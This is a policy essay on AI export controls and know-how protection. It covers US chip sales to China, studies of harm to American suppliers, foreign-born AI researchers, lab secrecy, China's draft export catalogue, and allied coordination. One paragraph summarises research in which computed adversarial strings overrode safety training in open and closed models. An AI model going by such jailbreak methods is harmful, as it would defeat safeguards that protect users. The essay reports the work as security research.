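Chip companies argue that foreign sales pay for the research that keeps the United States ahead. Nvidia does not seem to be short of money for research. In the October quarter it spent $9.2 billion on operating expenses, including research, and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders. As long as other customers will buy nearly every chip Nvidia can have made, a ban on sales to China mostly changes who receives the chips. The H20 was an exception because Nvidia had designed it for China and few others wanted it.

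This reply depends on the boom continuing. If demand fell, Nvidia would want its Chinese customers back, but they might have settled on Huawei. Nvidia warned investors in August 2025 that it could be "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market, Fortune (2025) reported. Other American companies depend more on China than Nvidia does. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, got about 37 percent of its revenue there in its 2024 financial year.

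### A study of 156 American suppliers

The best evidence on a wider group of companies comes from *Securing Technological Leadership*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024). They collected the dates on which BIS added Chinese organisations to the Entity List and two related lists, then used a commercial database to find the American companies that had been selling to those organisations. Their share-price sample covers 250 listings between 2010 and 2022, which affected 156 suppliers.

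For each supplier, the economists used share prices from 150 to 50 days before the listing to learn how its shares usually moved with the market. From this they predicted a return $\hat R_t$ for each day $t$ around the listing, compared it with the actual return $R_t$, and added up the differences:

$$\text{CAR} = \sum_t (R_t - \hat R_t)$$

This total, the cumulative abnormal return, was −2.5 percent over the 20 days after a listing. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion across all 156 suppliers. That is a fall in what investors thought the companies were worth, so it is not comparable with a year's lost sales.

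The economists also compared affected suppliers with other American exporters to China in the same industry and of similar size, from three years before a listing to three years after it. The suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent relative to the other exporters. Their operating profit fell by about a quarter of its average level, but they did not significantly reduce capital spending.

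The suppliers also ended relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, 50 to 75 percent more often than the comparison group did. They may have feared that these customers would resell to listed companies, or be listed next. They did not make up for the loss with new customers in the United States or allied countries during the three years. The listed Chinese companies found new Chinese suppliers, and revenue rose at non-American companies that already sold to them.

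These results show that the controls hurt the suppliers, but they are weaker evidence about AI chips today. The share-price and accounting data end in 2022 and the customer data in the third quarter of 2023, so the study misses most of the AI boom. It found that suppliers failed to replace lost customers, which is not true of Nvidia. The economists did not test whether suppliers cut research, so their results cannot settle the chip companies' main argument. Their main comparison also leaves out 17 cases in which a customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the supplier's shares most. This choice favours larger effects, although the economists report that including all the cases gives similar, less precise results.

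Some of the cost reaches ordinary savers. A later study, *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk* by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, found lower and more volatile returns at mutual funds that held the suppliers' shares. A country might still accept such losses for its security. Crosignani and colleagues cite theoretical work in which export restrictions benefit the country as a whole even though they reduce its companies' value.

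### Who builds American AI?

Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading American AI laboratories are foreign-born, and conclude that a ban on foreign nationals locks most of these laboratories' engineers out of their own best models. That doesn't quite follow, because many people born abroad have become American citizens. But a laboratory that lost even a third of its engineers would struggle badly.

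They also cite MacroPolo, a research project that tracked researchers with papers at a leading AI conference. It found that more than two-thirds of the top researchers working in the United States had earned their first degrees abroad. In its later count, based on papers from 2022, 38 percent of this group had graduated from Chinese universities and 37 percent from American ones. The American share of all top researchers had fallen from 59 to 42 percent in three years, while China's had risen from 11 to 28 percent.

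Departures from the United States seem to explain little of that change. Of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. China has instead trained and kept many more people of its own. A 2025 study by Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China. The United States would probably lose more by discouraging the next generation from coming than by driving out people who have already settled.

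### The China Initiative

The Justice Department started its China Initiative in November 2018 to fight economic espionage, but many of its cases concerned academics accused of not telling funding agencies about their links with China. MIT Technology Review built a database of 77 cases in 2021 and found that only 19 included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, which covers spying and trade secret theft. Nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage. Several prosecutions of academics collapsed, including the case against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT. The department ended the programme in February 2022. Its review found no evidence of prejudice in the decisions to prosecute, but concluded that the programme had created a harmful perception of bias.

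In *Caught in the Crossfire*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied the effect on scientists. They surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent with permanent or tenure-track posts at American universities. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. The team also tracked moves through the addresses on scientific papers and found that departures to China had been rising. But the rise began before 2018, and China was offering better jobs and laboratories over the same years. Worried scientists may also have been more likely to answer the survey.

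Jia, Roberts and colleagues avoided some of these problems in *The Impact of US-China Tensions on US Science* by looking at what scientists published. They studied more than 113,000 American life scientists before and after the National Institutes of Health began investigating foreign ties in 2018, a campaign that overlapped with the China Initiative. Scientists who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries, especially after accounting for citations. The harm therefore extended beyond the people under investigation. The pandemic also disrupted work with China in these years and may explain some of the decline, and AI companies may react differently from medical schools.

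A nationality check would have let through most of the people accused in the TSMC and Samsung cases, who allegedly took secrets from companies in their own countries. Supporters of tougher rules can point to other insider cases, such as that of Linwei Ding, the Chinese engineer who took Google's files, but such checks exclude many honest people for each thief. If one engineer in 1,000 from some country would steal, an employer that barred them all would lose 999 honest engineers to stop one theft, and thieves of other nationalities could still apply.

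Vetting people by role makes more sense than vetting them by nationality. A company can check everyone who is able to copy the weights, whatever passport they hold, and leave most of its researchers alone. It can reasonably ask more questions of someone whose family a foreign government could threaten, since that is a specific risk the person and the company can discuss. This still burdens immigrants more than others, but much less than barring them from whole projects would.

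### When laboratories stop publishing

In 2017 Google published the design of the transformer, and OpenAI used it to build the GPT models that became Google's competition. By 2023 OpenAI was disclosing less about its own work. Its report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used, citing competition and safety. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some papers on generative AI by six months.

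In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy*, Daniel Gross measured how secrecy orders during the Second World War affected later inventions. The US patent office ordered the inventors behind more than 11,000 patent applications to keep their work secret, then lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. The orders kept sensitive technology out of public view, but also reduced and delayed inventions that built on it. The analogy with AI is imperfect because the wartime inventors faced legal orders, while an AI researcher can still take ideas to a new employer. Still, it suggests that a country that imposes secrecy loses some discoveries its own people would have made.

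Outsiders also have less chance to find faults in a closed model. In 2023 researchers led by Andy Zou used open-weight models to compute strings of odd-looking text that overrode the models' safety training. The same strings often worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The team needed the weights to compute the strings, so without open-weight models, somebody else might have found the weakness first and kept it secret. But by publishing their work, the researchers also showed attackers how to exploit the weakness.

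Companies can let selected outsiders test a closed model, but the terms of access are vague. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. RUSI expects independent testers to need more access as models become more advanced. But many security measures limit access, because each additional person who has it is another possible source of leaks.

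Publication also helps rivals, and a well-funded Chinese laboratory can use a good paper within weeks. American laboratories benefit from Chinese papers and models in the same way. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, credits DeepSeek's progress on R1 mainly to the company's own change in reinforcement learning, and notes that American companies distil Chinese open-weight models. If both countries stopped publishing, each would protect its own ideas but lose access to the other's. The United States might end up with a slight advantage because it has more compute for independent experiments, but its universities and smaller companies would lose a great deal.

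Delaying publication is often a good compromise. Many methods lose most of their value within months, so a company that publishes after six months gives away little, and other researchers can still build on the work. Findings about how models fail should come out sooner, once affected developers have had time to fix the problems. Much of today's secrecy is commercial and would continue without any government policy, so it would be wrong to attribute all of its harm to national security.

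### What does OpenRouter measure?

Graylin and Rosenwasser claim that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 percent to about 61 percent on OpenRouter, which is among the most striking evidence that America is losing customers. But the first figure is a share of all tokens and the second is a share of usage "among the top models", so part of the rise may come from the change of base. A December 2025 study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz put Chinese open-weight models at about 13 percent of all tokens over the previous year, and close to 30 percent in their best weeks.

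Software developers who use OpenRouter can switch models by changing a line of code, so they are unusually sensitive to price. OpenRouter's figures leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly and companies that buy from a model's developer or a large cloud provider. In late 2025 Google alone was processing roughly 40 times as many tokens as OpenRouter. The figures also leave out companies that run open-weight models on their own servers, so they undercount Chinese models in one important respect.

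Token share is also a poor guide to revenue. If customers sent 61 billion tokens to Chinese models at $1 per million and 39 billion to American models at $10 per million, they would spend $61,000 on the Chinese models and $390,000 on the American ones. The Chinese models would have 61 percent of the tokens but only 14 percent of the spending. Even that money may not go to China, because American companies also host Chinese open-weight models and keep the fees.

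Fedasiuk, citing an AI tools website, writes that Chinese models now account for most of the world's AI workloads, but no count of one routing service could establish that. RUSI observes that Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded model family on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Downloads are also a limited measure of use, because one program may download the same file thousands of times and a company may download it once and serve millions of people.

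### Are foreign customers leaving because of controls?

The best evidence of a lasting shift is that governments are building on Chinese models. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think are built on Qwen. RUSI reports that Huawei is marketing DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. A government that trains staff and writes software around one family of models may stay with it for years.

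The June shutdown cannot have caused these choices, since the Emirates released K2-Think in September 2025 and Singapore had adopted Qwen by that November. Graylin and Rosenwasser also present Z.ai's GLM-5.2 as a response to the shutdown, but Z.ai released it the next day, too soon for the shutdown to have affected anything but the timing and advertising. James Lewis of CEPA writes that European and Asian customers now look to "less erratic sources" for AI, but gives no figures.

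Price and the freedom to modify a model would attract many of these buyers to Chinese models even without controls. American companies use Chinese models too, though they have little reason to fear American export rules. If foreign companies moved to Chinese models faster than similar American companies after June 2026, fear of losing access would be a likely reason. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

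Other buyers want models of their own. RUSI describes new European Union proposals for home-grown AI and a British group, including the defence company BAE Systems, that plans a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". These projects will struggle to replace American suppliers soon. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI. They think smaller countries can realistically run and adapt models on their own hardware, but cannot train new ones at the leaders' pace. To do that, these countries will need open-weight models, and the best ones are now Chinese. American companies could win back some of these customers by releasing better open-weight models, though rivals could then use them too.

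### Protecting a few secrets or all of them

Whether a control is worth its cost depends on how much it reduces the chance of a leak and how much harm the leak would do. If a control lowers the yearly chance of a leak from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the leak would cost the country $L$, and the control costs $C$ a year, it is worthwhile when:

$$(p_0-p_1)\,L > C$$

The numbers in this example are invented. A country's laboratories have 100 secrets. Five are vital, and losing any one of them would cost the country $2 billion. Losing any of the other 95 would cost $20 million, because rivals would soon discover them anyway. Without protection, each secret has a 20 percent chance of leaking in a given year.

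The government could protect the five vital secrets strictly, with secure rooms and vetting for the few hundred people who need access. Or it could put weaker restrictions on all 100, for example by limiting the work of every foreign employee and requiring approval for every paper. The broad policy does the country more harm because it affects thousands of people, some of whom leave or never apply.

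| | Five secrets, protected strictly | All 100 secrets, protected loosely |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that a protected secret leaks | 5 percent, down from 20 | 15 percent, down from 20 |
| Loss avoided on vital secrets | $1,500 million | $500 million |
| Loss avoided on ordinary secrets | None | $95 million |
| Cost of the policy | $300 million | $1,000 million |
| Net result | Gain of $1,200 million | Loss of $405 million |

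Loose protection prevents an average of $1 million a year in losses for each ordinary secret (5 percent of $20 million). A restriction that costs more than that per ordinary secret each year does more harm than the leaks it prevents. For a vital secret, a five-point cut in risk is worth $100 million, so a restriction that wastes money on one project could be worth its cost on another.

The broad policy does better if it costs little. At $200 million, its net gain would be $395 million, which is why basic measures such as two-step login make sense everywhere. Officials may also misjudge which secrets are vital. If only two of the five they chose to protect strictly were vital, the narrow policy's net gain would be about $309 million, less than that of the broad policy at $200 million. If only one were vital, the narrow policy would barely cover its cost.

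Fedasiuk proposes a narrow policy on distillation. He would punish Chinese laboratories for large-scale fraud, such as creating fake accounts, but would not restrict the technique itself. He argues that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable because any customer can turn a model's answers into training data. If American companies could offer only models that nobody could distil, two or three leading laboratories would gain at the expense of every other developer.

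The calculation treats each secret as separate, which favours the narrow policy. A rival that collected 60 ordinary secrets might be able to assemble a complete training recipe worth far more than 60 times $20 million. Protecting ordinary secrets would then be worth more, especially against a single spy or hacker who could take them all at once.

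## How do China and other countries guard their own AI know-how?

China began restricting exports of AI technology in August 2020, two years before the first broad American chip controls. It added entries to a catalogue that its commerce and science ministries maintain. The catalogue has two parts, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), a translation. The first lists technologies that nobody may export. The second, which is much longer, lists "restricted" technologies, which require an export licence.

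The 2020 entries included technology for "personalized information push" services, which choose what each user sees. China added them three weeks after President Trump ordered a ban on dealings with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. From then on, no American buyer could get TikTok's recommendation algorithm without Beijing's consent. When a joint venture led by American investors took over TikTok's US business in January 2026, ByteDance kept ownership of the algorithm and licensed it to the venture.

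### Manus and Meta

An algorithm can also leave the country when a foreign company buys its developer. Manus, an AI agent built by a Chinese start-up, became famous in spring 2025. That summer the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and in December Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine South Wind Window. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two of the founders from leaving the country.

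In April China's state planning agency prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and told the parties to undo it, although the deal had already closed. Manus announced in August that it was independent again. Beijing's hold over the founders probably helped it reverse a deal between an American company and one based in Singapore. But Meta had months to learn how Manus's agent worked, and its engineers still have whatever knowledge they gained.

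Chinese critics called the company's move abroad "bath-style", meaning the company had tried to wash off its Chinese origins before a sale. New State Council rules on outward investment, which took effect on 1 July, make such moves harder.

### The October 2026 draft

On 16 October, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI, and allowed public comment until 15 November. Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or transfer control of its owner to a foreigner. The last requirement would cover a deal like Meta's.

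A large model is restricted if it meets any one of three conditions:

- its training took at least $10^{26}$ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its abilities rank in the world's top ten

The first condition uses the same threshold as the American control on model weights that BIS never enforced. The second covers Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, falls short of the second condition but qualifies under the third because of its ranking, according to 荣. The third condition is hard to plan around because a rival's release can move a company's model into or out of the top ten.

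The draft sets thresholds for AI agents too. For example, it would restrict an agent that can coordinate at least 60 copies of itself or other agents at once with enough speed and consistency. It would ban exports of high-performing agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work, and of tools that write and mutate malicious code. It would also restrict some chip designs and the fast connections that join chips into large clusters.

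How the technology reaches foreign users matters most to them. The table is based on the ministry's explanation in 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua, and the article in South Wind Window.

| What a Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells foreigners access through an app, website or programming interface | No licence |
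| Shares technology that is already public | No licence |
| Publishes the weights of a new restricted model | Automatic licence |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Installs an unpublished restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Exports a model trained on China's "core data", its most sensitive legal category | Banned |

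The Chinese draft requires a licence, if only an automatic one, for publishing the largest models, but it does not restrict the use of chatbots. It therefore does nothing to stop foreign companies from distilling Chinese models through paid accounts. American practice in June 2026 was almost the reverse, since Washington treated the use of a chatbot as an export but did not restrict published weights.

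### Is Beijing closing its open models?

Beijing considered going further in July, when officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models, including unreleased ones. Officials also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). MacCarthy wrote that month in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (2026) that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed.

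The October draft is much milder than that. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), citing an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered their open releases and overseas licensing by 22 October. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November. That model roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 in British hacking tests, so it would have been an obvious one to stop if Beijing had wanted to keep its strongest models at home.

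But officials will now learn of a major release before it happens, and they could stop making the licence automatic. Since 2023 companies have also had to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms before offering the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence opinion. In *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*, Hogue-Spears expects Beijing to extend this system to dangerous abilities if it decides to tighten control. He thinks open-weight release would be the hardest decision, because nobody can recall weights once they are released, and releasing them is China's most successful way of spreading its AI abroad.

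The official reasons for openness are to build a developer community and help poorer countries. 玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from the broadcaster's account, adds a safety argument. Training a top model takes tens of thousands of chips but testing one takes far fewer, so publishing the weights lets many more people look for dangers. That is true, but publishing them also lets more people remove the safeguards.

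The commercial reasons are probably stronger. A company that is short of chips cannot serve the whole world from its own data centres, but foreign customers can run its open-weight models in their own. Customers who distrust a Chinese service may also accept a Chinese model on their own machines. These reasons will weaken if Chinese companies get more chips or if one of them takes a clear lead, since giving its work away would then lose a company more sales.

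### Limits on travel

China also tries to protect AI know-how by limiting where its experts travel. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travellers might reveal secrets, or that American authorities might detain them and use them in negotiations. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had handed over their passports.

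The evidence for these limits comes from journalists' sources rather than a published rule, so it is hard to know how many people they cover. They resemble the travel limits at the strictest level of RAND's scale for protecting secrets and have similar drawbacks. A researcher who cannot travel learns less from foreign colleagues, and a talented student abroad has one more reason not to come home.

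Know-how also leaks from China to the United States when Chinese engineers type their employers' code and problems into American chatbots. MacCarthy reports that Chinese authorities long tolerated people using these chatbots through foreign proxies, but recently told them to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing a risk of American surveillance.

### Rare earths as leverage

China's best reply to foreign technology controls lies in rare earths rather than AI models. It refines about 90 percent of the world's supply of these metals, which are used in magnets for motors, hard disks and chipmaking machines. On 29 September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended its Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by organisations on the list. Ten days later China announced new rare-earth controls. *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*,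 by the Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan, sets out this sequence.

The new controls borrowed heavily from American law. For the first time, China required foreigners to get its permission before sending certain goods from one foreign country to another, according to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*. China also adopted its own 50 percent ownership rule. Officials would review exports case by case if they were for developing logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or memory chips with 256 or more layers, as Thomson Reuters' *China expands export controls on rare earths, battery materials, and related technologies* explains. Mayer Brown (2025) describes similar case-by-case review for AI. China also required licences for know-how, including mining, refining and magnet-making methods, technical help with installing or repairing equipment,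 and disclosures to foreigners inside China, which are treated much like deemed exports under American law.

Trump and President Xi Jinping met at the end of October, and both governments then suspended their new rules for a year. It was the second time that year that Washington had eased technology controls in return for Chinese minerals. That summer it had lifted restrictions on chip-design software as China resumed rare-earth shipments.

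This leverage weakens when China uses it. After China withheld rare earths from Japan during a dispute in 2010, Japan paid for mining elsewhere and cut China's share of its supply from about 90 percent to about 60 percent. But that took more than a decade, far longer than the weeks a trade negotiation takes. Meanwhile, China has kept tightening its enforcement. In June 2026 it asked the public to report companies that evade its mineral controls, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities*.

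Some Chinese researchers think their government could do much more. The Star's *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies* (2026) describes a study that used patent data and expert opinion to pick 63 technologies China might control. The researchers believe China's system still lags behind those of the United States, Britain, Germany and Japan.

### Core technologies in South Korea and Taiwan

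South Korea and Taiwan have few frontier AI models to protect, but the AI industry depends on their memory chips and processors. Both have laws that punish leaks of listed technologies more heavily than ordinary trade secret theft.

| | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| What the list covers | More than 70 technologies in 13 fields, including chips, displays, batteries and ships | 22 technologies on the first list in 2023, including chipmaking at 14 nanometres and below |
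| Penalty for taking them abroad | At least 3 years in prison, and a fine of up to 6.5 billion won (roughly $4.5 million) | 5 to 12 years for doing so on behalf of a foreign power, and a fine of up to NT$100 million (roughly $3 million) |
| Limits on staff | Companies may sign agreements with key experts not to join foreign rivals, and may ask officials for their travel records | People on mainly state-funded projects need permission to visit mainland China, even for up to three years after leaving |
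| Enforcement | 27 cases of leaks abroad that police sent to prosecutors in 2024, 20 of them involving China | More than 100 investigations of illegal recruitment by Chinese companies between late 2020 and early 2025 |

The enforcement figures count different things, so they do not show which country loses more. A rise in cases could also mean better policing.

Korea's law also covers exports by the technology's owner. A company that developed a core technology with public money needs approval to sell it abroad or to be acquired by a foreign buyer, while one that funded its own research generally has to notify the government.

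These rules also apply to engineers who move to companies in allied countries. In 2024 a Seoul court ordered a former SK hynix engineer to stop working for Micron, an American memory maker, until a two-year agreement with his old employer ran out. He would have owed 10 million won, about $7,500, for each day he disobeyed. The worst alleged thefts from Samsung and the alleged theft from TSMC happened despite these laws, so heavy sentences do not deter everyone. A time-limited agreement with a few hundred key engineers seems a better tool than a travel rule for thousands, particularly if the employer pays them for the months they cannot work elsewhere.

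Taiwan has also taken on some of the enforcement of US export controls. *Kína szigorítja az AI-technológiák exportját* (2026), from the small Hungarian hardware site HardverFokusz.hu, mentions that Taiwan made exporting advanced chips and servers to China a punishable offence as part of a deal with the United States.

### Why the Dutch and Japanese followed Washington

The United States cannot easily enforce its own controls without help from the Netherlands and Japan, which make chipmaking machines that China cannot yet replace. It can pressure both countries because their machines contain American parts or rely on American technology. In October 2023 it claimed authority over some of ASML's older lithography machines, even when they contained little American content. The Dutch government extended its own licence requirement to the same machines in September 2024. ASML then applied for licences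 in The Hague instead of Washington, but its sales to China were no freer than before. In December 2024 the United States exempted the Netherlands and Japan from its broadest equipment rule because they had similar rules.

The Dutch and Japanese governments thus copy American controls partly to keep foreign officials out of domestic decisions, but they also have reasons to stop short of what Washington wants. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024 and around 40 percent of those of Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest equipment maker. Japan's 2023 rule covers 23 kinds of equipment and does not name China. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened to cut Japan off from minerals its carmakers need if it tightened its rules further.

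The Dutch faced this kind of retaliation in autumn 2025. The day after BIS published its 50 percent rule, the Dutch government issued an order giving itself powers over Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips whose Chinese owner was on the Entity List. It said it feared the owner would move technology and production out of Europe. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, European carmakers began to run short of parts, and the Dutch suspended the order in November. The government had an interest in keeping the know-how, but China could hurt Dutch allies faster than the Dutch could find another supplier.

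### Countries with no frontier developer

Most countries have neither a frontier laboratory nor a machine that everybody needs, so they have few AI secrets to lose. The greater danger for them is that someone else will cut off their access to AI, as happened to Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski consider this a matter of national defence. If attackers use the best models and a country's defenders cannot, its hospitals and power companies fall behind even if nobody has stolen anything from them.

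Woodward and Rogoyski suggest combining several protections, since each has a weakness. A country could negotiate guarantees of access. These would have to come from the US government, because an American developer must obey it even when it has a contract with another country. They doubt that such promises are ever fully credible. The United States long kept the ability to deny its GPS satellite signals in a crisis, and Europe spent billions on its own Galileo system despite decades of alliance. A guarantee is more believable when the other side has something to lose by breaking it. The Netherlands could offer cooperation on lithography, but most countries have less to bargain with.

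Running models on domestic hardware is more affordable than it sounds. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, the 18 H100s needed to hold Kimi K3 would cost:

$$18 \times \$30{,}000 = \$540{,}000$$

A single training run of $10^{26}$ operations would cost roughly $140 million in rented chips, about 260 times as much. One copy of the model could keep a ministry's most important work going, but it would serve only a small number of officials and engineers. A service for a whole population would need far more chips.

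Open-weight models make this possible, but they are imperfect insurance because a producer can still withhold the next model. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing might restrict its companies' future releases, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. The October draft gives Beijing a legal way to impose such restrictions. A country relying on these models would then still have a working one, which is much better than none, but it would fall further behind each month.

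Neighbouring countries could also pool their money. The European Union announced plans in 2025 for several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If those chips matched the average Nvidia chip made in 2026, each site would have about a third of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2. That might be enough to train a good model, though the members would have to agree on who runs the site and who gets to use it. Most of the chips would be American, so Europe would remain just as dependent on American export policy, even though it would rely less on American models.

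Countries will need skilled people as well as chips, and those people may be getting easier to find. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford's AI Index, which reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89 percent since 2017. Some of those who don't move there could build and run models in other countries.

### Could allies act together?

Export controls work best when every supplier applies them, which is the argument for coordinating them. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a committee called COCOM to restrict sales to the Soviet bloc. It began work in 1950 and had 17 members by the end. It was not based on a treaty, but any member could veto another's request for an exception. Members could veto only the sales they were told about, and in the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly supplied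 the Soviet Union with equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

COCOM closed in 1994. The 42 members of its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, agree on lists of sensitive goods, but each government decides for itself which sales to license, and the others have no veto. Adding an item requires the consent of every member, including Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, agreeing on new entries became so hard that the United States and several allies began to adopt matching national controls outside the arrangement. In 2024 the United States offered easier licensing for quantum and advanced chip technology to countries that had adopted such controls.

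These smaller groups are the most realistic model for AI. A handful of governments control the supply of advanced chipmaking machines, and they share enough of an interest to keep most of those machines from China. COCOM had an easier task because its members sold relatively little to the Soviet Union, whereas China is one of the largest customers of ASML and Tokyo Electron. The allies would need to share the losses, and Washington would need to keep its policy steady. Chatham House notes that American reversals make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. A Dutch minister can reasonably ask why ASML should give up sales to China while the US government takes a quarter of the proceeds from Nvidia's sales there.

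Joint controls on models would be much harder, because China supplies many of the best open-weight models and would not take part. MacCarthy doubts that other countries would join an American boycott of Chinese models after seeing American ones disappear overnight. He proposes that governments agree on safety tests for models from every country, and that websites host only models that pass. China would have more reason to join this system than one designed to hold it back, but the tests could not stop people from using weights they had already downloaded.
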